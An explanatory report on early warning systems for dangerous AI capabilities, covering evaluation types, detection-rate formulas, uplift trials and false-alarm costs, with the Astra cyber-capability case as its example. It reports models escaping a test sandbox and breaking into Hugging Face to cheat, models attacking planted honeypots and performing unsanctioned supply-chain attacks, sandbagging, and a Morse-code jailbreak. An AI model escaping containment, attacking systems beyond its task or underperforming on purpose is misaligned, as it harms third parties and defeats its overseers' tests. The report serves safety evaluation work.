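# Early warning systems for dangerous AI capabilities: shared testing environments and coordinated red-team exercises

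## What an early warning is and what it rests on

An early warning system for artificial intelligence is a set of tests, people and procedures for noticing that a model is gaining a dangerous capability while there is still time to act. A dangerous capability is one that could cause severe harm, either because a person misuses it or because the model acts harmfully on its own. The usual examples are breaking into computer systems and helping to make biological weapons. Most of the concern is about frontier models, the general-purpose models that are among the most capable of their time. The companies that build these models test them, and government institutes and specialist firms also test some of them.

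Such a system is needed because models pick up their abilities in training. Developers don't write these abilities in by hand, so they have to find out afterwards what a model can do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) warned that a company could train a model with skills in deception, cyberattack or weapons design without seeking them.

### The parts of a warning

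A warning needs a signal, usually a test result, and an observer competent to interpret it. It needs an alarm threshold, the point at which the observer raises the alarm instead of only recording the result. It also needs a channel to people who can act, and those people need an effective response. The warning is early because the alarm threshold is set below the capability threshold, which is the level of ability, fixed in advance, at which stronger protections are supposed to apply.

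A case from August 2026 has all of these parts. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model, Astra, and within a few days its internal evaluations showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. The company's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, defines a "Critical" level of cyber capability. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and turn them into working attacks (zero-day exploits), or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, tightened network access and the protection of the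 model's parameters, and monitored everything the model did as an agent.

The alarm threshold is the vaguest part of the example. OpenAI's post gives no score for triggering the alarm. The trigger was the judgement of testers and experts that they could not rule out the worst level. Twenty-five days later, on 1 September, the company concluded that Astra did meet that level.

### Five ways of looking at one model

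Testers can examine the same model for the same hazard in several ways, and the results need not move together.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do when testers make it try. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have scored so well only because it had seen the material in training, so the company built a new set from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported before. Outside testing was consistent with these results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security-testing firm Irregular, reports that Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges in a suite built on current commercial software, compared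 with 14% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

The protections around a model interfere with this kind of test. Testers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore give models access to the open internet and switch off some safety filters, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

Propensity is how readily a model does a harmful thing that it is able to do. OpenAI based its main propensity test for Astra on an accident in July 2026, when other OpenAI models escaped their sandbox (the isolated environment meant to contain them) during an internal cyber evaluation and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, for information that would help them cheat. OpenAI then took the hardest tasks from that evaluation and planted extra targets, or "honeypots", in the surrounding test infrastructure, which a well-behaved model would leave alone. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System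 Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, at its highest reasoning setting, mounted a substantial attack on the honeypots 55.4% of the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that two planted services in unusually hard tasks give limited evidence about anything else. On 28 September, UK AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it depends on, more often than previous OpenAI models had. The two tests gave opposite comparisons between Astra and its predecessors, so a propensity result can't be assumed to hold outside the situation in which testers obtained it.

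Safeguards are the refusals, filters, account checks and monitoring that keep users from misusing a model, and a safeguard test measures whether they work. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. Astra was also much better at attacking computers, which the refusal rate alone would not have shown.

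Red-teaming is a method in which people or programs play the adversary and look for failures, and testers use it for more than one of these purposes. The term comes from military war games by way of cybersecurity. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted in 2025 that AI testers often use it interchangeably with capability elicitation, which means bringing out a model's full ability. The two overlapped in OpenAI's testing of Astra. Automated attackers searched for jailbreaks, which tests safeguards. Experts also set the model against a hardened browser, and it built a chain of exploits that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the machine underneath, which is evidence of capability. In either use, according to CSET, red-teaming can prove that a weakness exists but cannot guarantee that there are none, and its results apply only to the model at the time of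 testing.

Incident monitoring means watching what models do in actual use, or by accident during tests. Its signals tend to come after some harm has begun, so it is mostly useful as a warning about the next model or a larger harm of the same kind. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, gave OpenAI the idea for the honeypot test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats the break-in as the point where two risks that can exist separately came together. An obedient model may be dangerous because it helps a criminal, and a model may break rules while trying to help without endangering anyone. At Hugging Face, models with strong hacking skills used them for purposes their operators had not intended.

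### In time for what?

Lead time is the time between a warning and the point at which the capability can do harm. It depends on the harm in question, so people who call a warning timely may have different deadlines in mind.

The strictest deadline for a warning is the end of training. Before then, a developer can still change the training method, settle for a weaker model or stop. Meeting this deadline matters most if the concern is the model's own behavior, since a powerful model that pursues the wrong goals could do damage before anyone outside the company knows the model exists.

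The next stage is internal use, when company staff use new models as coding agents before public release. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for Critical-level models at this stage too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the Astra alarm, accordingly describes strengthening monitoring, alignment and containment "across all stages of the training process".

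Public release is the natural deadline for misuse by outsiders, provided that nobody steals the model first.

The last deadline falls when open-weight models can do the same. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run and modify it, and one careful company's safeguards then protect much less. The lead time before this deadline gives defenders a chance to repair their systems. In AISI's cyber tests, DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, a closed model released five months earlier. In the institute's 2025 tests, the lag was six to ten months. The institute adds that this does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the more recent jumps at the frontier.

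The Astra alarm was early by one of these measures, coming 27 days before the model's release on 3 September. It was late by another, because there was already internal work with Astra to pause.

### The proposal of 2023

The idea entered AI policy under this name on 25 May 2023, when Google DeepMind published *An early warning system for novel AI risks* (Shevlane, 2023), a post announcing the paper by Shevlane and colleagues. The co-authors came from several universities and research institutes and from the rival companies OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper was about extreme risks, defined as harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or comparable disruption of the social and political order.

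Shevlane and colleagues proposed two kinds of evaluation. Dangerous-capability evaluations were to establish whether a model could cause extreme harm. The capabilities they listed include cyberattack, deception, weapons acquisition, and a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested and to spread copies of itself. Alignment evaluations were to establish whether the model had a propensity to use its capabilities harmfully. As a rule of thumb, they would treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. A model can therefore be classed as highly dangerous on its capabilities alone, and good behavior in tests is part of the case for deploying it anyway. They expected comprehensive alignment evaluations to be the hardest to build, because a model must behave well across a great range of settings.

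The results were to inform four decisions:

- **Training:** whether to begin or continue a training run, and by what methods.
- **Deployment:** whether to release a model, to whom and with what guardrails.
- **Transparency:** what to report to regulators, other developers, researchers and the public.
- **Security:** how tightly to isolate and monitor the model and protect its parameters.

The warning would be early mainly because it would inform the decision to train a model. Before a large run, developers would study weaker models, left over from previous runs or built as experiments, and try to forecast what the planned model would be able to do. They would then test at regular intervals during the run. The tests would need to cover a wide range of difficulty so that researchers could follow a model's progress towards a danger threshold. An alarm threshold cannot be based on a test that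 every model fails until one passes it.

Shevlane and colleagues called evaluation necessary but not sufficient. Some capabilities might emerge only at larger scale, with no sign of them in smaller models, and a model aware of its situation might behave well only during the test.

### The argument in five premises

Behind the proposal, and behind the company policies and government testing that came after it, lies an argument that can be set out like this:

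1. Precursors appear before the dangerous capability does.
2. Tests bring out what the model can do.
3. A competent tester gets access early enough.
4. The finding reaches someone able to act on it.
5. A response works in the time left.

If all five premises hold, an early warning system can prevent the harm. Strength in one does not make up for failure in another, so an excellent test is no use if its result is never shared. If, for illustration, each premise had a 90% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all five hold would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

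An early warning system also needs enough lead time for the finding to reach someone with authority and for the response to then take effect. A lead time that is long enough to switch off a feature can be far too short to repair the software of a national power grid.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies the premises about precursors and tests as assumptions that safety cases often rely on. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe. As Barnett and Thiergart word the assumptions, a model that does not show a capability in evaluations likely cannot cause harm with it, and evaluators will observe precursor capabilities before dangerous ones develop. Both researchers, who are at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consider neither assumption secure.

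In their account, success in an evaluation sets a lower bound on a model's abilities, because a model that completes a task can certainly do it. Failure sets no upper bound, because better prompts, tools or further training might have brought success. On one set of software flaws, a new set of tools raised the same model's score from 5% to 71%. This makes OpenAI's phrase about Astra, "cannot rule out", look odd. If no evaluation can establish that a capability is absent, the phrase is literally true of every model, so it has to mean that the evidence had become strong enough to worry about.

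For misuse, Barnett and Thiergart say that an upper bound on the model's abilities may not be needed. Testers only need to be better than attackers at drawing out those abilities, and they can have advantages that attackers lack, such as versions of the model without safety training. They lose that advantage if someone steals the model's parameters. For a model acting on its own, Barnett and Thiergart think an upper bound is still needed, because the model might use abilities that testers never found or underperform on purpose.

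Evaluators who test for precursors hope for a "safety buffer", a gap in difficulty between the precursor and the dangerous capability. Barnett and Thiergart describe two ways to lose it. The gap may be narrower than expected, so that the dangerous capability arrives between scheduled tests, or a single improvement may produce both the precursor and the dangerous capability, leaving no gap. They conclude that evaluations can indicate "the latest point at which action must be taken" but that nobody should count on them to give warning before a catastrophe.

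The remaining premises concern institutions more than models. They cover who may test, whom testers may tell, and what anyone can do about what they find. How much a system needs each of the five premises depends on when it must give warning. If the only aim is to keep a dangerous model from the public, testers could in principle do without precursors, because they could detect the capability itself in the finished model before release. A system meant to warn before training ends has no finished model to test, so it depends entirely on precursors.

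## How test coverage sets the chance and the delay of detection

Testers have a limited set of tests, spread unevenly over easier and harder tasks, and any test can miss an ability the model has. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) gives formulas for the chance that testers will notice a dangerous capability at all, and for how late they should expect to notice it.

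### The formula, step by step

Bova and colleagues place danger on a single scale, y. A higher y means a more severe capability, which is presumably harder for an AI system to reach. The system's true level of danger at time t is y_t, which nobody can observe directly. It tends to rise as AI improves.

Every test targets some level on this scale. The test sensitivity, r(y), is the rate at which tests around level y detect an ability that the system really has. Because it is a rate, not a probability, it can exceed 1. We can picture detections as scattered at random along the scale. At a sensitivity of 2, testers can expect two detections for every level the system has climbed, and at 0.5, one for every two levels.

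The testers' estimate, ŷ, is the highest level at which any test has detected danger. Tests aimed above y_t automatically fail, since the system can't do what they demand, so the estimate can fall short of the truth but never exceed it. For the estimate to be no higher than a given ŷ, every test between ŷ and y_t must have missed. The chance of that is

F(ŷ) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from ŷ to y_t.

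The integral adds up the test sensitivity between the two levels. The function exp(−x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −x, which shrinks quickly as x grows. To derive the formula, we start with the probability density of the highest detection. At level y, this density is the rate of detection there times the chance of no detection above it, so f(y) = r(y)F(y). Dividing by F(y) shows that r(y) is the slope of the logarithm of F. Integrating from ŷ up to y_t, where F must equal 1, gives the formula.

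If the sensitivity is a constant k, the integral is k times the distance. The chance that testers underestimate the system by two levels or more is then 2% (exp(−4)) for k = 2 and 37% (exp(−1)) for k = 0.5.

Bova and colleagues use three measures of how well a set of tests performs:

- **Bias** is the average estimate minus the true level. By this definition it is negative, because testers underestimate the danger, although Bova and colleagues call it positive. With constant sensitivity k its size settles at 1/k.
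- **The probability of a missed crossing** is the chance that the system passes the danger threshold and climbs to the top of the scale without any test above the threshold detecting it.
- **The expected lag** is the average delay between a crossing and its detection, counting only the crossings that testers do eventually detect. Its unit is AI progress, not months.

### A worked example

Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10, the danger threshold is at 5, and the true level rises by one per time step. Bova and colleagues compare a strong set of tests with a weak one. They plot the two sensitivities without stating them in the text, but values of 2 and 0.5 reproduce their results. The strong tests reveal the crossing half a time step after it happens on average, and the weak tests one and a half steps after.

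Five levels of tests lie above the threshold, so the weak tests miss the crossing altogether with probability exp(−0.5 × 5) = exp(−2.5), or about 0.08. The strong tests miss it with probability exp(−10), or roughly 1 in 22,000. Even the weak tests do fairly well because they cover the whole scale evenly.

Suppose that evaluators run out of money for the harder tests, so sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. One level above the threshold keeps its original sensitivity, and the next four have a sensitivity of 0.1. The total sensitivity above the threshold is then 2 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.4 for the strong tests and 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9 for the weak ones, so the chances of a miss are exp(−2.4) and exp(−0.9).

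| Tests | Threshold | Chance of missing the crossing | Average lag if detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, at every level | 5 | below 0.0001 | 0.5 steps |
| Weak, at every level | 5 | 0.08 | 1.5 steps |
| Strong up to level 6, then 0.1 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.47 steps |
| Weak up to level 6, then 0.1 | 5 | 0.41 | 1.27 steps |
| Either, with 0.1 above level 6 | 8 | 0.82 | about 1 step |

The last row concerns a threshold beyond the range that the tests cover well. Bova and colleagues report that the chance of a miss exceeds 80% for both sets of tests. They don't give the threshold's level, but 8 fits their results, since exp(−0.1 × 2) is 0.82. The quality of the tests below level 6 doesn't affect this chance.

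The averages in the lag column can be misleading because they leave out crossings that testers never detect. Removing the harder tests made the weak set much worse, but lowered its average lag from 1.5 steps to 1.27 because testers now missed the crossings they would have detected late. A real record of how quickly testers caught dangerous capabilities would have the same problem, since it can only contain the ones they caught.

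### Tests on both sides of the threshold

Bova and colleagues also test the effect of concentrating effort above the threshold. They swap the sensitivities, so that testing is poor up to level 6 and good only beyond it. If the later tests are strong, testers rarely fail to detect the crossing altogether, but they detect it nearly a full step later than before. They also get almost no warning before the crossing. With a sensitivity of 0.1, the formula puts the average estimate at about 1.1 when the system has reached level 5.

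Testers could fix the delay by adding strong tests immediately above the threshold, but they would still not see the system approaching it. Bova and colleagues point out that governments and companies need time to prepare a response, and that they may cut the budget for testing if they see no rise in capabilities. The threshold may also be set too high, in which case harm can begin below it.

Concentrating tests on the current frontier fails because errors accumulate. Testers choose the next tests by extrapolating from past estimates, so if those estimates were too low, the new tests will be too easy as well. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing a fixed budget between tests near the current estimate and tests of more severe capabilities. They add that testers who start late must build the same coverage in less time and with less knowledge of the trend.

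*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) similarly advises testing at the critical level and within a margin of it. Its example of a threshold is an AI system that succeeds 10% of the time at writing code that spreads between computers on a network and does damage there. Designers should agree on such a threshold beforehand rather than debate it once the results are in. OpenAI's alarm over Astra left room for that debate because no published score supported it.

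The reliability of an early alarm also depends on the tests below the capability threshold. If the threshold is at level 5 and the alarm is at level 4, the same arithmetic gives testers an 86% chance (1 − exp(−2)) of raising the alarm before the system reaches level 5 with the strong tests, and a 39% chance (1 − exp(−0.5)) with the weak ones. Moving the alarm down to level 3 raises these chances to 98% and 63%.

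### Where real testing departs from the formula

All these probabilities depend on a sensitivity that nobody has measured. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* contains no full case study, because evaluators report how often a system completes their tasks, and it is hard to convert that into the rate at which they detect a given level of danger. The numbers in the example are illustrative and serve only to show how gaps in testing affect misses and delays, which also depends on several assumptions.

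The single scale is a simplification, but a comparable one has had some success in describing general ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) gave each of 179 AI models one number for capability and each of 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) one number for difficulty, then fitted these numbers to 1,324 scores. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fit explained on average 71% of the variation. But some of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, and several did worse on one that involves images. If danger has several dimensions, testers who cover cyberattack well still learn little about biology. Capabilities can also be more dangerous together than separately, for instance when a system that plans well over long periods is also good at deception.

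A severity scale also leaves out the many ways of asking for the same thing. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites an AI system that reliably gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only after the system's release. Everyone already knew that bomb-making was a severe risk, but the testers had evidently not tried asking in Morse code.

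The formula also assumes there are no false positives. Real tests produce them, for example when a system has seen the answers in training, which was OpenAI's worry about Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench. Taking the highest detection as the estimate makes this problem worse. If testers run 100 tests beyond a system's ability, and each has a 1% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The estimate is then no longer a safe lower bound, so testers need to confirm a single alarming result with a second test that doesn't share the first one's flaws.

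Results are also assumed to last, so the estimate never falls once a test has detected a capability, and each advance in AI makes only the tests between the old and new levels informative. In practice, old tests can lose their value as AI systems change. Repeating them can still be worthwhile, because better prompts or tools may bring out an ability that the same test missed before.

By adding up sensitivities, the formula treats misses at different levels as independent. This may be its most generous assumption, and it is also the least noticeable. Bova and colleagues assume the same of new tests added at an existing level. Suppose two sets of tests each miss a capability 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 9% of the time. If both rely on the same weak software for running the AI system as an agent, they may fail together, and the figure stays close to 30%. More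 tests of the same kind then add much less than the formula predicts.

Lastly, the formula does not account for "sandbagging", in which an AI system underperforms on purpose. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes sandbagging as a way for a model to conceal risky abilities in tests of dangerous capabilities. Sensitivity would then fall at the levels where it matters most. Bova and colleagues expect deception to become easier and then harder to detect as a system gets better at it. A system with a little skill at deception may show it only in settings that suit it, so testers must search widely. The skill gets easier to find as it becomes general, until the system starts to use it on the tests themselves.

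### How competition thins out the tests

The sudden drop in sensitivity above level 6 was an arbitrary choice for the example, but *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* gives a possible reason for such a drop. The first company to release a product gains users, and its users attract others. A company that can guess when its rivals will release has a soft deadline, so it keeps the time for testing short and predictable. At first it can still afford good tests. As the rewards grow, it spends less on new tests.

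In the simulation, the consequences appear late because the early spending leaves a stock of tests ahead of the AI systems. For a while, the estimates become more accurate. Once the systems overtake the tests, sensitivity collapses, the estimates become heavily biased just past the danger threshold, and testers will probably never detect that a system has crossed it. Bova and colleagues consider this pattern especially dangerous because the good early results may persuade people that the risks are well understood. Rapid progress adds to the problem because when companies make a few large jumps instead of many small ones, testers get fewer chances to learn how danger rises with general ability.

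This simulation assumes that spending declines, and Bova and colleagues describe the evidence for such dynamics in practice as tentative. Part of that evidence is that leading companies give outside evaluators little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) also report this in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, along with limited access to the models and to information about them. They expect wider access to reduce the number of missed capabilities.

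Competition can also affect the threshold itself. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) argues that a company that adopts a weaker or less verifiable threshold puts pressure on the others to match it, and proposes common minimum thresholds that outsiders could audit. Competition does not make the erosion inevitable. OpenAI restricted its own work on Astra in August 2026, in the middle of intense competition. But OpenAI was responding to tests it already had, and the simulation is about whether companies will keep paying for future tests.

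### From lag to calendar time

A planner can use a lag measured in steps of progress only after converting it to months. The illustration below does this with invented figures. It uses the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

Suppose a capability becomes dangerous at a certain time horizon, and testers set the alarm at a quarter of that horizon. The time horizon then has to double twice to get from the alarm to the threshold. If it doubles every 4 months, which is near the faster end of measured rates, the alarm level is reached 8 months before the threshold. In the worst case, testing and response take up 6 of those months. The model passes the alarm level just after a round of tests, the next round starts 3 months later, the tests take a month, and the response takes two.

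| | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Notice between alarm level and threshold | 8 months | 16 months |
| Wait for the next round of tests | −3 | −3 |
| Running the tests | −1 | −1 |
| Carrying out the response | −2 | −2 |
| Time left over | 2 months | 10 months |

If progress were half as fast, the remaining time would be five times as long, because the institutions take 6 months in either case. With a doubling time of 3 months, no time would remain.

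Even this assumes that the tests detect the capability at the first opportunity. If one level on Bova and colleagues' scale equals one doubling of the time horizon, the strong tests' average lag of half a level adds 2 months at the faster pace, which uses up the margin. The weak tests lag by one and a half levels, or 6 months, so the response is complete 4 months after the threshold. At the slower pace, the lags are 4 and 12 months. The response is then complete 6 months before the threshold with the strong tests, but still 2 months after it with the weak ones.

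Planners can recover time by testing more often or preparing the response in advance. Anterola and colleagues cite a count by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that only 9 of 12 company safety policies had requirements on how often to test. The remaining option is to lower the alarm level. Each halving adds one doubling time, so an alarm at an eighth of the threshold would add 4 months at the faster pace.

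### What false alarms cost

Testers who lower the alarm level will raise more false alarms. Ho and colleagues measured a similar trade-off when they tried to detect a sudden acceleration in AI progress. In simulated data with moderate noise, their method detected a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the observation period. They recommend using the method to prompt further investigation, not as proof.

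They also ran it on the historical record and found that progress had become 1.95 times as fast from April 2024. The alarm was set at a factor of 2, so this acceleration did not trigger it. A slightly lower threshold would have caught the acceleration but produced more false alarms in the simulations.

False alarms are especially hard to avoid when the event being tested for is rare. *Detecting Bioterror Attacks by Screening Blood Donors* examined a proposal to test all blood donations for signs of a biological attack. If the test wrongly flagged just one healthy donation in 10,000, it would raise 1,390 false alarms a year. One attack a year would produce 3.7 true detections, so fewer than 3 alarms in 1,000 would be real. Testers of frontier models examine far fewer cases, so they won't face thousands of false alarms, but each false alarm may delay a valuable product.

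How many false alarms are acceptable depends on what a response costs and how much damage it prevents. *The Limits of Earthquake Early Warning Accuracy and Best Alerting Strategy* sets this out for earthquakes, where A is the cost of acting on an alert and D is the preventable damage. With a warning system, users pay A for every alert, correct or false, and D for every missed earthquake. Without one, they pay D for every earthquake. The system therefore saves money as long as D/A is greater than 1 plus the number of false alerts per correct one. If the damage is 50 times the cost of the response, users can tolerate up to 49 false alerts for each correct one. If the response prevents the damage only half the time, the limit falls to 24.

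For catastrophic risks, D is enormous, which seems to justify a very sensitive alarm, but nobody knows D well. Anterola and colleagues estimate expected harm as the number of attempts times the chance of success times the harm per success. They could fill in this formula for cyberattacks, largely with their own assumptions, but found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number. The harms of false alarms and missed dangers also fall on different people. As *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes about the thresholds that trigger an audit, some of the people affected will more readily tolerate needless audits, and others will more readily tolerate dangerous systems that escape scrutiny.

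The earthquake formula also assumes that people respond to the hundredth alert as they did to the first. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes workplaces where designers set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing anything. Most of the alarms are false, so operators trust them less, react more slowly and respond less often. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared areas of the United States with different false alarm rates between 1986 and 2004, and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms were more common, other things being equal. Earlier research had found little evidence of such an effect, so its strength is debatable. Motivated reasoning, which Bova and colleagues list among the barriers to good testing, is another reason to expect the effect in AI companies. They describe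 staff facing a deadline who dismiss an early warning as a false positive and then look for tests that support the dismissal.

A very sensitive alarm can also look better than it is, because one that goes off for half of all new models will come before many dangerous capabilities by luck alone. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), which studies failures within a model's answers, such as getting stuck in repetition, corrects for this. It sets a false-alarm budget, the largest share of healthy answers that may set off the alarm, and counts only the early warnings each method gives beyond those from random alarms under the same budget. The same comparison would make sense for capability tests if testers had enough known cases of models crossing a capability threshold.

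Some of the damage depends on how people phrase the alert. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that compliance suffers most when the public takes alerts as yes-or-no predictions that keep failing, and suggests presenting them as signs of raised risk, as fire-danger ratings do. OpenAI's statement that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra was this kind of alert. The response can begin with a modest step, such as another round of tests, and move to drastic measures only if the evidence gets stronger. That keeps A small for most false alarms, so testers can set the alarm threshold lower.

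## Signals that can come before a dangerous capability

Early warning is possible only if some measurable ability appears before the dangerous one, so that testers can set an alarm threshold below the capability threshold. Testers look for such precursors with question sets, graded tasks, simulated attacks and experiments on people. They also extrapolate from one model to the next, or from a small model to a large one. The signal closest to real harm takes months to obtain, and most of the quick ones are far removed from real harm.

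### Question sets

The easiest signal to collect is a model's score on an exam. Testers give the model a few hundred questions and a program scores the answers, so they can repeat the exam for every new model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two private question sets, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 open-ended questions on experiment design, laboratory technique and the output of computational tools. Experts, mostly with PhDs, scored 38% on biology and 48% on chemistry. In 2022 models did clearly worse than the experts on biology. Models overtook the experts at the beginning of 2024, and by 2025 they exceeded the expert baseline by up to 60%.

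If this was a warning, it came in early 2024, and it isn't clear what it was a warning of. AISI acknowledges that knowledge alone is far from enough for a model to match the laboratory support that a PhD researcher gives. Another AISI test shows part of the gap. Models could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid (a ring of DNA used in genetic engineering) in online databases, even when their instructions were high-level and named none of the sequences. But they struggled to design the whole plasmid, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order.

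A question set measures a narrow kind of knowledge precisely. With 280 questions, chance shifts a score near 50% by only about six points either way. But testers can infer little from the score about what anyone could do with the knowledge, and once models outscore the experts, it is hard to judge how much additional danger a further rise indicates.

Question sets work better as a trigger for expensive tests. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the policy of Magic, a company that builds coding models. If a Magic model exceeds 50% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, at the end of a training run, the company must add a full system of dangerous-capability evaluations before substantial further development. The threshold is crude, but it leaves little room for dispute about whether a model has crossed it.

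### Task ladders and simulated attacks

Tests graded by difficulty can show progress on easier tasks before any model completes the hardest ones. AISI sorts its cyber tasks into four levels, from novice to expert. In early 2024 models completed just over 10% of the apprentice-level tasks, and by late 2025 they completed half. The first model to complete expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of human experience, came in 2025. Anyone tracking the apprentice-level results had about a year's notice. A year after that first success, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*.

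The notice depends on the rungs being in the right order for models, and designers tend to order them by what people find hard. Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on the same suite of real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The older model did equally well on the first three difficulty levels, and Astra did better on the Hard tasks than on the Medium ones. Chance may explain some of this, but a tester who expected success on Easy tasks to come well before success on Hard ones would have had no such warning from these results. The zeros in the last row give no warning either, because a model that is about to solve an Elite task gets the same score as one that is years away.

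Simulated attacks test whether a model can combine separate skills. AISI's range "The Last Ones" is a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*, testers count the steps and mark nine milestones, from initial reconnaissance to full network takeover. Testers can therefore see partial progress before any model finishes.

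These simulations are slow to build. *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (KBY Technologies, 2026) reports that AISI took five months to build its newest range, Zero Energy, and that models solved it the first time the institute used it. The simulations, including Zero Energy, also have no security team watching or responding, so success in one doesn't show that a model could avoid detection in a live network.

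### Uplift trials

An uplift trial tests whether people can do more harm with a model than without it, which is the most important question for misuse. OpenAI ran one for biology and published it in January 2024 as *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. The company meant it as a tripwire that would indicate a need for caution and further testing.

The study included 50 biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly gave half of each group the internet alone and the other half the internet plus GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 used a research version that answered dangerous questions directly. Participants worked on written tasks covering the stages from an idea to the release of a biological agent, and graders marked the answers out of ten.

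With GPT-4, experts scored an average of 0.88 points higher for accuracy and 0.82 points higher for completeness, while students scored 0.25 and 0.41 points higher. None of these differences was statistically significant. This is weak evidence of safety, because groups of 25 are small. A comparison of two such groups has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 0.8 standard deviations, which most researchers would call a large effect. OpenAI also had no agreed figure for how much uplift would be dangerous, so even after a significant result, someone would have had to judge whether to raise the alarm. The study also didn't include any laboratory work.

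*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports a laboratory trial that ran from June to August 2025. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with language models or with the internet only, on tasks that together model the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The main endpoint was completing that workflow, which 5.2% of the group with models and 6.6% of the internet-only group did.

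Those percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76, so one more success in the first group would have made the two groups about equal. A standard 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from about 0.2 to 2.8, so the result is compatible with models cutting novices' chances by four-fifths or nearly tripling them. The study would have needed roughly 320 people in each group, four times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true doubling from 6.6%.

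The finer measures, however, favored the group with models. It did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests modest help, but the interval includes 1, which would mean no help.

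AISI found a much larger effect on written protocols. Non-experts who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports this as "almost five times more likely", which treats odds as probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54% in the other group, which is 2.7 times as likely. The two trials are compatible because a feasible protocol is one of many things a novice needs, and most of Hong's participants failed at some point in carrying one out.

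Uplift trials give poor early warning because these intervals are wide and the trials are slow. Hong's trial was published eight months after it began, and by then the developers had released stronger models. A null result for the old models couldn't rule out uplift from the new ones. Repeating the trial for every release would require a laboratory and hundreds of recruits. The trials are probably more useful for calibration, since they can show how well a model's score on a cheaper test predicts what people can do with its help.

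### Trend lines over successive models

A trend line fitted to existing models can be used to estimate when a later one will cross a threshold. AISI does this for cyberattacks by tracking time horizons on its own set of tasks. It timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. It then fitted an exponential curve to the time horizons of the best models at each date.

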